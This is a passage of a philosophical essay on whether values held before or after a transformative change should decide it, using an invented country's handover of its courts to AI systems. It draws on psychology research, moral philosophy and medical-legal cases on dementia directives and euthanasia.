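Present values can be badly mistaken. In 1959, Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, and in 1971 they voted nearly two to one in favour. Someone who judged only by the electorate's existing values in 1959 would have had to accept the result, although women, who had the most at stake, had no vote.

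People may also overestimate how long their values will last. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 people aged 18 to 68, recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness, to rate how important ten values, such as success and security, were to them. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the changes that 30-year-olds predicted, for instance, with those that 40-year-olds remembered, because both covered the same decade of life. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages but still present among people over fifty. The researchers found the same pattern for personality in 7,519 people, and for favourite music, food, holidays, hobbies and best friends in 7,130.

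They also looked for a practical cost in a study of 170 people. Some said how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and their average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see a concert in the coming week by their favourite band of ten years ago, and their average was $80.

Such gaps could arise if people remember changing more than they did. For personality, the researchers checked this against a survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about a decade apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the survey scored 0.52, the participants' memories 0.51 and their predictions 0.65. Remembered change seems to have matched actual change, while predicted change was smaller. The researchers did not check this for values.

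Critics soon questioned the design. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, noted that nobody had followed the participants to check their predictions, and that the American survey used a different personality questionnaire. For people who expect to change but don't know in which direction, the best prediction may be no change. The concert comparison was unfair because people knew what their old favourite band had done in the meantime.

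David Berreby reported on the website Big Think that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had raised a related objection. Suppose a woman has an independent 30 percent chance of changing each of five favourites over ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she answers "the same" five times. But the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, and on average 1.5 of them will. If she later reports one or two changes, that doesn't show she predicted badly. This is a serious problem for the study of favourites. But Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 other people simply how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and the objection doesn't explain why those looking ahead again expected less change than those looking back remembered.

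Later studies are mixed. Unlike the 2013 study, Harris and Busseri's *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (2019) used data that tracked the same 2,390 Americans over about eighteen years. Asked how satisfied they would be in ten years, 38 percent were right about how much their satisfaction would change, 26 percent expected too much change and 36 percent too little. Most people did not underestimate change, though underestimating was more common than overestimating. Satisfaction also isn't a value, since a person can become happier without any change in what they care about.

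The closest test for values comes from Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*. On a scale from −1 to 7, British students remembered their values changing by an average of 1.61 points over the past ten years and expected a change of 1.09 over the next ten. Chinese students in Macau remembered 1.18 and expected 1.10, so the two groups differed mainly in how much change they remembered. The students were about 19 and 22 on average, so they were recalling what they had valued as children. For life satisfaction, Haas and Omura (2021), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found a gap between remembered and expected change in both the United States and Japan, but it was about twice as large in the United States.

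The evidence that people underestimate change is stronger for personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much different characteristics change over a lifetime. The participants rated personality traits as changing less than almost everything else. But in records of 166,971 people in four countries, traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and sometimes more. However, the participants were judging people in general. Expecting little change can also be accurate for particular traits and ages. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 expected their openness and extraversion to stay the same for ten years, which fits the usual course of those traits.

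People may be better at predicting that their values will change than at predicting how. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, found that people see their values as changing between past, present and future. In their first study, British undergraduates expected to care more about helping others and also more about wealth and power, although when one of these concerns grows, the other usually shrinks. Voters might similarly expect to grow fonder of quick verdicts without becoming less interested in public life.

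None of these studies asked people to predict their own values and then checked the predictions years later, so the evidence for an illusion about values is weak. Even if people do have this illusion, it doesn't follow that their later values are better. It would mean that voters were too confident about how long they would keep caring about elected judges. They would then risk giving up too much to protect something they would soon care less about, much as the concertgoers overpaid. Making an irreversible handover because it suits what people want this year would be equally risky.

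### Working towards a value not yet grasped

A person can suspect that her values are too narrow without deferring to whoever she happens to become. Agnes Callard describes how in *Aspiration* (2018), using the example of a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student doesn't yet love the music and may have to bribe herself to stay awake, but she already sees something in it and knows that she sees it poorly. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they rest on a partial grasp of a value and that the student expects to understand them better as she goes on.

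Aspiration takes time, and Callard criticises accounts that compress it into one decision. A would-be parent may spend years caring for other people's children, picturing family life and revising the picture. Her earlier values guide these steps, and each step can correct them. This partly answers the objection that present values are narrow, because a person can use the values she has to find out what they are missing. The student's eventual love of music also seems to count for more than the gladness of people who took the pill, because she worked towards it for reasons she could partly understand beforehand.

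Callard's account doesn't entirely favour the earlier self, since the student treats the person she is trying to become as a better judge of music than she is. People can also aspire to things that turn out to be worthless, and many changes in values don't come from aspiration. A voter already drawn to even-handed justice might aspire by observing an AI-run court, arguing with its verdicts and gradually coming to trust it, but a voter who merely expects ten years under the new courts to change her mind isn't aspiring, because she is doing nothing to bring the change about.

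### The verdict for the invented country

As the table showed, the before-the-change standpoint favours keeping control. The later 80 counts against that only if the voters already care about their later satisfaction, or if it reflects something they value now but have not yet understood. They can still try AI-run courts in one province, or let an AI system draft budgets that officials read and amend, because neither step requires them to rely on values they don't hold.

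Judging by the values held before the change gives different answers depending on where a country starts. Suppose the neighbouring country, fifteen years into its own handover, gets a chance to take its courts back. Its citizens now hold the later values, so those are the values held before this change. They score AI control at 80 and human control at 30, so by the same standard they should leave the courts as they are. The two countries would reach opposite results by the same rule, which gives no way to tell which of them has the better courts.

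The standpoint also does not entitle voters to bind people who will no longer share their values. The voters might pass an unamendable law against any future handover, or hand over control to AI systems with objectives permanently fixed to the values of the day. Either would be a form of value lock-in and would need a justification beyond the fact that the voters held those values when they voted. The same problem arises if the country does hand over control and its people come to approve. An official who restored the old courts in year twelve, against the wishes of the citizens living then, would be acting for the original voters much as the Russian's wife acted for her young husband, except that the official would have made them no promise.

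## Should the values held after the change decide?

Twelve years into the handover, a fifty-year-old citizen of the invented country has brought cases before both human and AI-run courts, and she prefers the AI-run ones. When she voted, she had used only human courts. Most people would trust someone who has tried two restaurants over someone who has tried one, and much of the appeal of the after-the-change standpoint comes from the same thought.

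### People who know both sides

John Stuart Mill gave this idea its classic form in *Utilitarianism* (1861). To rank pleasures by quality as well as amount, he proposed asking competent judges, people equally acquainted with two pleasures and equally able to enjoy both. If all or almost all clearly prefer one, Mill counts it as the more valuable. A contented fool may disagree with Socrates, but he knows only his own side of the question. The voters seem to be in the fool's position, since none of them has lived under AI-run courts.

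The later citizens also have to live with the result. A man of twenty who smokes heavily because he doesn't care now about his health at sixty seems to overlook a reason he already has. Parfit thought that theories basing all reasons on a person's own desires cannot explain this, and that this was a serious weakness. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right about how far the intuition extends, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

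One reply is that a deep enough change turns the person into someone else, who then gets the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Chan's version of this argument, which concerns Pascal's Wager, where anyone who comes to believe in God stands to gain infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, he has no selfish reason to seek it, because the happiness would not be his. This reply has little force in the invented country, where a citizen who stops caring about public participation keeps her memories, her family and her job.

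The condition that judges must be able to enjoy both pleasures causes more trouble. Mill knew that people who once loved poetry or philosophy sometimes sink into idle comfort. He answered that they have lost the capacity for nobler feelings by not using it, so they no longer qualify as judges. Citizens who have gone twelve years without sitting on a jury or arguing about a budget may have lost a capacity in the same way, or they may have outgrown a chore. Deciding which requires a view on whether taking part in public decisions is worthwhile, and the competent judges were supposed to settle that.

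### From "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it"

People often conclude that they should do something because they expect to be glad later that they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She saw that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and she concluded that she should work, which looks like good reasoning.

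She then applies it to the parents of a deaf baby deciding whether he should have a cochlear implant. Deafness has shaped the characters and friendships of their deaf friends, who don't wish that their own parents had chosen otherwise. The parents expect that if they decline the implant, they will love their son as the person he becomes and be glad of their choice, so they conclude that they should decline. Harman thinks this is a mistake, even though the reasoning has the same form as hers about the film.

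Both pieces of reasoning seem to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if a person reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference, and that she will then be no worse placed to know or evaluate the facts, she should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If a woman knows that tomorrow, with evidence at least as good as today's, she will reasonably expect rain on Sunday, she may as well expect it today. Harman thinks the principle may hold for beliefs because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about Sunday's weather is the same on both days. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change from one day to the next, partly because it depends on whom a person loves.

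Harman considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of conceiving a child. If the girl goes ahead, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Yet she should wait, because her life would go much better if she became a mother later. When deciding, she cannot appeal to her love for the child, because the child does not exist yet. Harman concludes that the girl's later gladness would be reasonable but her decision to conceive would still be wrong.

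The deaf child is a more disputed example. Harman holds that being deaf is worse than being hearing, a claim many Deaf people reject. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, also rejects it and thinks the parents may well be right to decline the implant. But she agrees with Harman that the parents' reasoning is bad, and she points out that parents who chose the implant could defend their choice with the same reasoning.

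Harman's example of joining the army reserves in peacetime is closer to a handover. She imagines someone who doesn't mind being lazy and likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make this recruit tough and respectful of authority, and she would come to value both traits. Harman thinks the recruit's later gladness would not show that she should enlist, but admits that the mistake is less obvious here. Critics have suggested that Harman's argument works only where love for a particular person explains the later preference. She replies that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe a narrower version. That is too quick, since someone could accept the principle except where new attachments explain the preference. It would then matter whether the later citizens had judged the courts well or had merely grown attached to them.

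### Being glad of a wrong decision

Bernard Williams thought that a later success could sometimes justify a choice, not just make a person glad of it. In *Moral Luck* (1976), he describes a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people with strong claims on him to pursue his art in Tahiti. Williams argues that only success can justify the choice, and the painter cannot know when he leaves whether he will succeed. If an injury on the voyage ended his career, the choice would be neither justified nor shown to be wrong. If he reached Tahiti and turned out to have no great gift, it would have been a mistake.

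Success would also change how the painter judges his choice. His life would then get much of its meaning from the paintings, so he could not wholeheartedly wish that he had stayed at home. Williams accepts that the painter may still be unable to justify himself to the family he left. On this account, good results could justify the vote for a handover in retrospect, though citizens who lost by it would still have a fair complaint. The account would not help the voters decide, since they have to vote before they know the results.

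R. Jay Wallace disagrees with Williams about justification. In *The View from Here* (2013), he describes how attachments limit regret. A mother who conceived at fourteen and loves her child is unconditionally glad that the child exists. She knows the child would not exist if she had waited, so she cannot, all things considered, wish that she had. But her decision to conceive was wrong when she made it, and Wallace thinks it stays wrong. He extends the point to comfortable people whose careers and pleasures depend on unjust inequalities. A professor who loves his work may be unable to wish away the whole history that made his university possible, but his love for the work is no evidence that the history was just.

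Many citizens of the invented country would have attachments like these by year twenty-five. An engineer might have spent her career checking AI verdicts and married a man she met at work. If a pollster asked whether she wished the country had voted against the handover, she would say no, because that would mean wishing away her marriage. She could still think the vote was unwise, but a pollster who asked only whether she wished it had gone differently would count her among the handover's supporters.

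### Each choice produces people who approve of it

If the invented country keeps control, it ends up ranking control above the handover by 60 to 40, and if it goes ahead with the handover, it ends up ranking the handover above control by 80 to 30. It will be glad of either choice, so its later approval is no reason to prefer one over the other.

The argument that the people who have to live with the result should decide doesn't settle the question either, because the values those people hold depend on the decision. If the country hands over control, people with the later values live with the decision for twenty of the thirty years, but if it keeps control, people with the earlier values live with it for all thirty.

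Harman also rejects the inference that voters cannot choose wrongly if people will approve of either choice. A fourteen-year-old would later be glad whether she conceived now or waited, but conceiving now would still be unreasonable. The voters therefore have to compare the options in some other way.

They might compare the strength of the approval, since 80 is more than 60. Harman's counterexample is Mary, a mother of four who just manages to combine her family with a happy career. A fifth child would leave her and her other children considerably worse off. If she stops at four, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible, but if she has the fifth, she will love the child and find the idea of life without it unbearable. She would be much more strongly glad of the worse choice, because love arouses stronger feelings than prudence does. In the country's case, nothing so far shows that the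 80 and the 60 are even on the same scale.

Later attitudes can guide a choice if they differ between the options. Howard proposes that a decision is justified if the person it affects would reasonably be glad of it and reasonably regret the alternative. Her test would justify spending the evening on the paper, because Harman would be glad to have worked and sorry to have gone to the film. Four combinations of these attitudes are possible for the country.

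| If control is kept, people later | If control is handed over, people later | What voters can infer |
|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | nothing either way |
| regret it | approve | a reason to hand over |
| approve | regret it | a reason to keep control |
| regret it | regret it | nothing either way |

The first row describes the invented country, and the last describes Cheragh and her novel. The case in the second row could arise if the backlog of cases grew so bad under human judges that even people with the earlier values wished they had voted for the handover.

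### Policies that create their own approval

Governments already rely on later approval when they nudge people, steering them with a default, a warning or a reminder while leaving them free to choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) responds to the economist Robert Sugden, who had asked what this test means.

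This standard is often easy to apply. Meredith wants to lose weight, and calorie labels help her choose lighter meals. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and the pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit. Both wanted the result beforehand and are pleased with it afterwards. Sugden doubted that people often admit to self-control problems like Ted's, but when Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70 percent said they had one.

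The test gives no clear answer for another of Sunstein's characters, also called Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and keeps it. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in an expensive plan with generous cover, and she likes and keeps that one too. Since she had no preference beforehand, the default created the preference by which she judges it. Sunstein concludes that officials must then assess directly which plan leaves people better off, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He still thinks the test is useful, because it excludes any plan that Mary would dislike once she had it. But he admits some discomfort with a test that officials can pass by changing what people want, and he recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

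In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) maintains that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the test, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. The blog post *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises a further point from his reply, that if people's preferences depend on the context officials put them in, those preferences cannot show which context officials should choose.

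A handover is harder than Mary's case in two ways. First, unlike Mary, the voters have a prior preference, and the handover reverses it. Sunstein gives a similar example in Jonathan, who enjoyed phoning friends while he drove until vivid warnings put him off, and who now cannot imagine why anyone would do it. His new view is easy to trust because the warnings drew his attention to a real danger, but the later citizens may have learned nothing comparable. Second, the change is much larger. Paul and Sunstein think that a direct measure of welfare might settle some life-changing choices where people would be happy either way, but they see serious questions about whether the goods involved can be compared. Officials could compare Mary's two plans by price and cover, but they have no obvious unit for comparing quick verdicts with a share in governing.

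John Rawls considered an extreme case, which Howard retells. A psychiatrist plans to give a patient shock therapy that will make her abandon one philosophical belief for another. Afterwards she will sincerely endorse both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement would do nothing to justify the treatment. The psychiatrist can explain why she will be glad only by saying that he will have treated her. Howard thinks Rawls goes too far, because every value has some cause and parents shape their children's values all the time. A child whose parents made him take piano lessons may later defend them by talking about music. His gladness counts for more than the patient's would if the therapy had simply produced it, because he can give reasons that do not mention the lessons.

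### What an experiment can show

Even a good experiment would have difficulty separating the merits of AI-run courts from their effects on people's values. L. A. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy explain the problem in *Transformative Treatments* (2018). They use "treatment" to mean anything whose effect researchers study, including a drug, a school or the birth of a child. Researchers assign people to the treatment at random, so the untreated group shows how the treated people would have fared without it, and the average difference between the groups is the effect. But if the treatment also changes what people care about, the two groups no longer judge their lives by the same values.

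Suppose the country chooses ten provinces by lot to get AI-run courts and leaves ten others as they are. Fifteen years later, people in the first group rate their courts at 70 on average, and people in the second rate theirs at 60. The gap might mean that AI-run courts are better at giving people what they always wanted. It might also mean that people now want something else, which AI-run courts supply, and would rate these courts at 50 by their former values. The ratings fit both explanations, and adding more provinces would not show which is right. Doctors face the same problem when they ask patients to rate health conditions that have changed what they value, and so do companies that learn from users' ratings of AI conversations.

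Researchers could learn more by measuring delays and wrongful convictions, which do not depend on anyone's values, and by asking people at intervals how much they care about hearings before a human judge. If that concern faded in the first group and held steady in the second, the researchers would know that values had changed, but not which values should count.

### When later approval is evidence

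Harman and Howard differ on how much to trust future gladness by default. Harman thinks that expecting to be glad is normally a good, though defeasible, reason to believe that one should act. On the evening with the paper, she would be glad she had worked because working was the better option, so her gladness was a sign of the better choice rather than what made it better. She says the inference is defeated if the gladness is unreasonable, comes from misleading evidence or arises from love for someone, or if the person cannot identify with who she would otherwise have been. Howard would put the burden of proof on whoever appeals to future gladness, because it is never sufficient on its own.

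Howard's default suits a handover better, since the voters can expect their values to change. People who rely on later approval should therefore be able to show where it came from. They should first ask whether those who approve remember life before the change. In year twelve, most adults do. By the end of the thirty years, nobody under thirty has seen a human judge at work in that country, so they can compare the AI-run courts only with what they have been told about the old ones. Even people who do remember may have revised their memories to fit their present views, so letters or court complaints from before the vote would be a useful check.

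It also matters whether people could have come to disapprove, which nobody who took the gladness pill could have done. Approval of AI-run courts means more if newspapers report the courts' mistakes, a party campaigns to bring back human judges and some people turn against the new system. It means much less if the same AI systems decide what people read about the courts.

Finally, the change might have damaged people's judgment. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be delighted with them. Howard discusses a subtler kind of damage, using a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family said on French television that his father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. Howard draws on Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences, in which people whose options have shrunk unconsciously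 come to want what is left. The clown may truly value his walk, or he may have come to value it only because he had no alternative, and nobody can tell which from his gratitude. Citizens of a country where no official can write a budget any more might likewise praise the AI systems' budgets because they have no alternative.

### Why regret says more

Some rough arithmetic shows why approval and regret are unequal as evidence. Suppose that a handover can be good or bad for a country apart from what its people later think of it, and that voters consider the two equally likely. Suppose also that people would come to approve of 95 percent of good handovers and, because they adapt, 85 percent of bad ones. If the voters then learn that a country approves of its handover, the chance that it was a good one is

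0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

That is barely more than they believed before. If they learn that the country regrets it, the chance is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 0.25

The figures are invented, but approval is weak evidence for voters whenever people are likely to approve whether or not the handover was good. Regret is stronger evidence because it arises despite the pressures towards contentment, including people's attachments and their wish to think that they chose well. The absence of regret is as weak as approval, for the same reason. If people approved of only 20 percent of bad handovers, approval would raise the chance of a good one to about 83 percent, so it matters a great deal whether they were free to disapprove.

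Regret can mislead as well. Cheragh's regret would not make her novel any worse. Harman leaves open whether an aversion as powerful as a mother's love could make it reasonable to regret a choice that was best in every way the person should care about. She considers torture but finds no convincing example. If such aversions exist, Howard's rule, which combines gladness on one path with regret on the other, would sometimes give the wrong answer.

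The most useful judgments may come from people who have been through the change but still hold their earlier values. Someone in year five of the handover, before values shift, has used both kinds of court and still cares about taking part in public decisions as much as she did at the vote, so she comes close to being Mill's competent judge. If she had voted against the handover and now preferred the AI-run courts, a change in her values could not explain it. The neighbouring country handed over its courts fifteen years ago, so it is too late for the voters to ask its people in year five. But they can read the letters to newspapers and complaints about verdicts that those people wrote at the time, and they should give these more weight than the same people's contentment today.

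## How do medicine and law choose between a person's earlier and later wishes?

The invented country's voters can spend months on their neighbours' old letters and complaints, but a doctor whose patient has dementia and pneumonia may have only a day to decide on treatment. The doctor may also have a document in which the patient asked, years earlier, for the opposite of what she seems to want now. Doctors, judges and health officials face such conflicts often enough to need rules for them.

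### Margo's directive

The document such a doctor holds is usually an advance directive. The case philosophers discuss most is that of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik got to know as a medical student. According to *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022), Margo painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. In *Life's Dominion*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that if Margo had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment in the event of dementia, doctors should follow it and let her die.

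Dworkin had developed the argument for this answer in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he asks why anyone should respect a choice that seems bad for the chooser. He concludes that choices deserve respect because they allow people to shape their lives by their own values, which he calls the integrity view. He rejects the evidentiary view, which holds that we should respect choices because people usually know their own interests best. That view doesn't explain why we let people smoke who agree that they shouldn't, or why we let a patient give up treatment so that somebody else can have it. Under it, Margo's directive would also carry little weight, because people judge poorly what will suit them in conditions they have never experienced. Under the integrity view, her directive keeps its authority, but her present wishes lack the authority of a competent person's, because someone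 with serious dementia can no longer see a single decision as part of a whole life. Dworkin calls the authority of such earlier decisions precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If the man begs while in his right mind, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if he begs while deranged by an accident, and would recover and be horrified by the transfusion, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy, because only a man in his right mind can cancel his own earlier decision.

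Dworkin admits that his view has harsh consequences. If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment he once refused in writing, respecting his autonomy would require doctors to withhold it. They might still treat him out of humanity, but they should not claim to be respecting his autonomy.

Precedent autonomy also covers only decisions that people actually made about the condition they are now in. In 1980 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed doctors to end dialysis for Earle Spring, a 78-year-old with dementia who was fully conscious and might have lived another five years. His wife and son said he would have wanted this. Dworkin objects that a family's account of how vigorous a man used to be cannot replace the man's own decision. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who disagrees with Dworkin about most of this, adds that Spring had accepted dialysis while he was apparently still competent.

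In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin also argues that following the directive would be best for Margo. He distinguishes experiential interests, which people have in things they enjoy doing, from critical interests, which they have in what they judge would make their lives go well as a whole. Margo enjoys her painting, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her last such view still applies. Since Dworkin ranks critical interests higher, he sees no conflict between respecting her and doing what is good for her.

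### The patient in the bed

Dresser, in *Life, Death, and Incompetent Patients*, attacked the law's reliance on past wishes in 1986, the year of Dworkin's essay. People who fall ill often revise their idea of a life worth living, but only those who are still competent can change their instructions to match. An incompetent patient gains nothing when others honour a choice she can no longer value, and she may suffer for it. Past wishes can lead to harmful treatment as well as harmful refusals of treatment, since a patient who once demanded every possible treatment may now experience it only as pain. Dresser wants decision-makers to assess the patient's present interests, meaning what she enjoys, what she avoids and what her well-being requires.

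Dresser also draws on Parfit's view of personal identity. On that view, if few psychological connections remain between the patient and the person who signed the directive, the signer has no better claim than a stranger to decide for the patient. Dworkin concedes that many of his conclusions would fail if dementia produced a new person, but he believes that identity survives it. Dresser's main argument doesn't depend on a change of identity, because a woman can remain the same person and still have interests that her younger self failed to foresee.

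Dresser (1995) argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* that doctors should sometimes disregard a patient's directive to hasten death when the patient, like Margo, can still enjoy and take part in her life.

Agnieszka Jaworska, whose argument Carter reports, disputes Dworkin's picture of dementia. She argues that many patients with Alzheimer's disease still have values, not just likes and dislikes. They think they are right to care about something, their self-respect depends on it, and it matters to them apart from how it feels. If so, Margo may have critical interests now, even without a view of her whole life. Dworkin could answer that these values are no more truly hers than opinions she voiced under a hallucinogenic drug. Carter doubts that people's real values have to fit a coherent life story, because illness and ordinary experience often disrupt such stories. At eighteen, Carter was sure that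 her life would be incomplete without a career in music, and she no longer thinks so. She concludes that decision-makers should overrule the directive when a painless treatment would save a contented patient.

Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, separates two questions that Dworkin treats as one, what is good for a patient and what respect for her autonomy requires. She imagines Rupina, who understood that some people with dementia are happy but disliked the thought of her life ending that way, and who signed a directive refusing treatment. Rupina is now happy, afraid of dying, and ill with a pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure. Hawkins argues that the antibiotics are best for her, because desires she no longer has do not determine what is good for her now. She leaves open whether doctors should follow the directive anyway out of respect for Rupina's autonomy.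 This restores the conflict between autonomy and benefit that Dworkin claimed to have removed. It seems the more accurate description, because it is hard to see how letting Rupina die would benefit her, even if it might respect her.

Hawkins also points out that many people with Alzheimer's disease are often frightened and anxious, so contented patients are poor examples of the usual case.

### The Dutch euthanasia ruling

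Pans (2022) summarises the leading Dutch case, in which the patient was a 74-year-old woman who was suffering badly. She had recently moved into a nursing home, where she was confused and angry, cried a great deal and wandered at night. In 2012 she had written that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer be at home with her husband, while she was still to some extent competent. She made another written request in 2015. By 2016 she could no longer express the wish properly, and her wish to die came and went. Her doctor did not discuss it with her and secretly put a sedative in her coffee. She rose up at the injection, either in resistance or because it startled her.

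Dutch law has allowed euthanasia under strict conditions since 2002, and prosecutors brought no criminal case against a doctor for carrying it out until 2018, according to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie (2020), a Dutch provider of euthanasia. A district court found that the woman's doctor had acted with due care. In April 2020, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld that judgment and explained when a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia:

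- The request must ask specifically for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express her will. Doctors may interpret it in the light of other evidence of what she intended.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Pain from another illness is the usual example, but dementia alone can be enough.
- Doctors may not act if the patient's words or behaviour show that her actual condition isn't the one she had in mind.
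- They have reason to consult two independent physicians beforehand instead of one.

The court added that patients may behave unpredictably during the procedure, and that doctors may have reason to give medication in advance.

Dworkin's Margo could not have euthanasia under these rules, whatever she had signed, because she isn't suffering. In Dutch law, a request for euthanasia permits a doctor to act but never obliges one to, and it counts only when the patient's present suffering supports it. The ruling therefore gives the earlier self much less power than Dworkin would. Its weakest point is its treatment of the sedative. A drug that prevents a patient from flinching also prevents her from resisting, and resistance is one of the few ways she can still show that doctors have misread her. *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* goes further, calling both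 this judgment and its companion, which quashed the doctor's disciplinary sanction, fundamentally flawed.

Official guidance soon followed the court. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which review every reported case, rewrote the sections on directives and dementia in their code of practice in 2020, according to their *Euthanasia Code 2022* (2022). The Dutch doctors' association, KNMG, had advised its members against euthanasia for patients with whom they could not communicate. It dropped that advice in December 2021, DutchNews.nl (2021) reported, so that doctors could consider euthanasia for patients with advanced dementia who had a written request. The committees were still using the 2022 code in their annual report for 2023.

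### Consenting in advance to treatment one will refuse

Some psychiatric patients ask doctors in advance to overrule their later wishes. They can do this with a self-binding directive, which lets people who use mental health services consent in advance to compulsory care in a future crisis (van Melle and Scholten, 2023). It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Parfit's young Russian wanted something similar from his wife, but he feared a change in his ideals, whereas these patients fear an episode of illness.

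A teacher with bipolar disorder might give away her savings and refuse medication during two manic episodes because she has never felt better. After each recovery, she wishes somebody had taken her to hospital sooner. A Washington State statute lets someone like her bind herself in advance by signing a directive. She must have capacity when she signs, and the directive must state that she consents to inpatient treatment and gives up her power to revoke it while incapacitated. If she later refuses admission, clinicians can rely on the directive only after examining her and finding that she lacks capacity, and they can keep her in hospital under it for no more than fourteen days. She can revoke it at any time while she has capacity.

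The teacher has better grounds for her instructions than Margo had, because she has been through mania and recovered. She can also rewrite the directive once she is well again if it works badly. The danger is that a doctor who is sure treatment would help may be too quick to see a refusal as proof of incapacity, when refusing a drug can be reasonable even for someone who is ill.

Many American laws on living wills, which refuse life-sustaining treatment, took the opposite approach. Dresser noted in 1986 that many states, including Texas, let people revoke a living will whatever their mental state. A confused patient could therefore cancel her refusal of treatment, although the teacher cannot cancel her consent to it. The difference makes sense because wrongly following a living will lets someone die, while wrongly following the teacher's directive keeps her in hospital against her will for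 two weeks.

### Who scores a year of life

Health officials face this conflict on a larger scale when they decide which treatments to fund. They compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and a year with an illness usually scores somewhere in between. One way to find the score is to ask people how many years in full health they would consider as good as ten years with the illness. An answer of seven years gives the illness a score of 0.7.

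People who have a medical condition, such as kidney failure treated with dialysis, often rate life with it more highly than people who are asked to imagine it. Healthy people tend to think about what they would lose, and may imagine that the first bad months would never end. They underestimate how well patients learn to manage and find other things to do. Patients may also have lowered their expectations or come to care about different things. As with the provinces' ratings of their courts, the gap alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

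Whether a health service uses the public's scores or patients' scores can decide what patients receive. Suppose the public scores a condition at 0.5 and patients score it at 0.7, and a health service is considering two treatments that each cost £100,000. One cures people who would otherwise live ten years with the condition. The other gives ten more years with the condition to people who would otherwise die.

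| Invented figures | Public's score (0.5) | Patients' score (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Cure | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 years gained, at £20,000 each | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 years gained, at £33,333 each |
| Life extension | 10 × 0.5 = 5 years gained, at £20,000 each | 10 × 0.7 = 7 years gained, at £14,286 each |

A health service that pays up to £30,000 for a quality-adjusted life year would fund both the life extension and the cure if it used the public's scores, but only the life extension if it used the patients' scores. This is because people who have adapted to their illness seem to have less to gain from a cure.

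England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what to fund, uses the public's scores. Patients answer a questionnaire about their mobility, pain, mood and daily activities, and a formula based on the preferences of a sample of the general public converts their answers into a number. The number therefore combines patients' knowledge of their condition with the public's values. The usual justification is that the public pays for the service and any of its members might fall ill, so their scores resemble the choices of people buying insurance. Dworkin raised the similar possibility that the care people with dementia receive might depend on the insurance they would have bought while competent.

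Sweden's pricing agency for medicines, TLV, has preferred scores from people who have the condition, which brings its method closer to Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test. These scores reflect what living with an illness is like, but patients who cope well may score their condition highly, and that can become a reason not to cure them. Similarly, citizens of the invented country score AI control at 80 by year fifteen, so an official who relied on those scores would see little to gain from fixing the AI-run courts' remaining faults.

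### From patients to a country

Doctors and judges let an earlier wish override a later refusal mainly when the person has lost the capacity to decide. The citizens of year twelve still have that capacity. They vote, raise children and can explain why they like the AI-run courts. By Dworkin's test, their change of mind stands, like that of a Jehovah's Witness who asks for blood while in his right mind. They may have lost particular skills, as the finance ministry has, but Dworkin distinguishes competence at a task, which varies even among healthy people, from the general capacity to direct one's life by one's own values.

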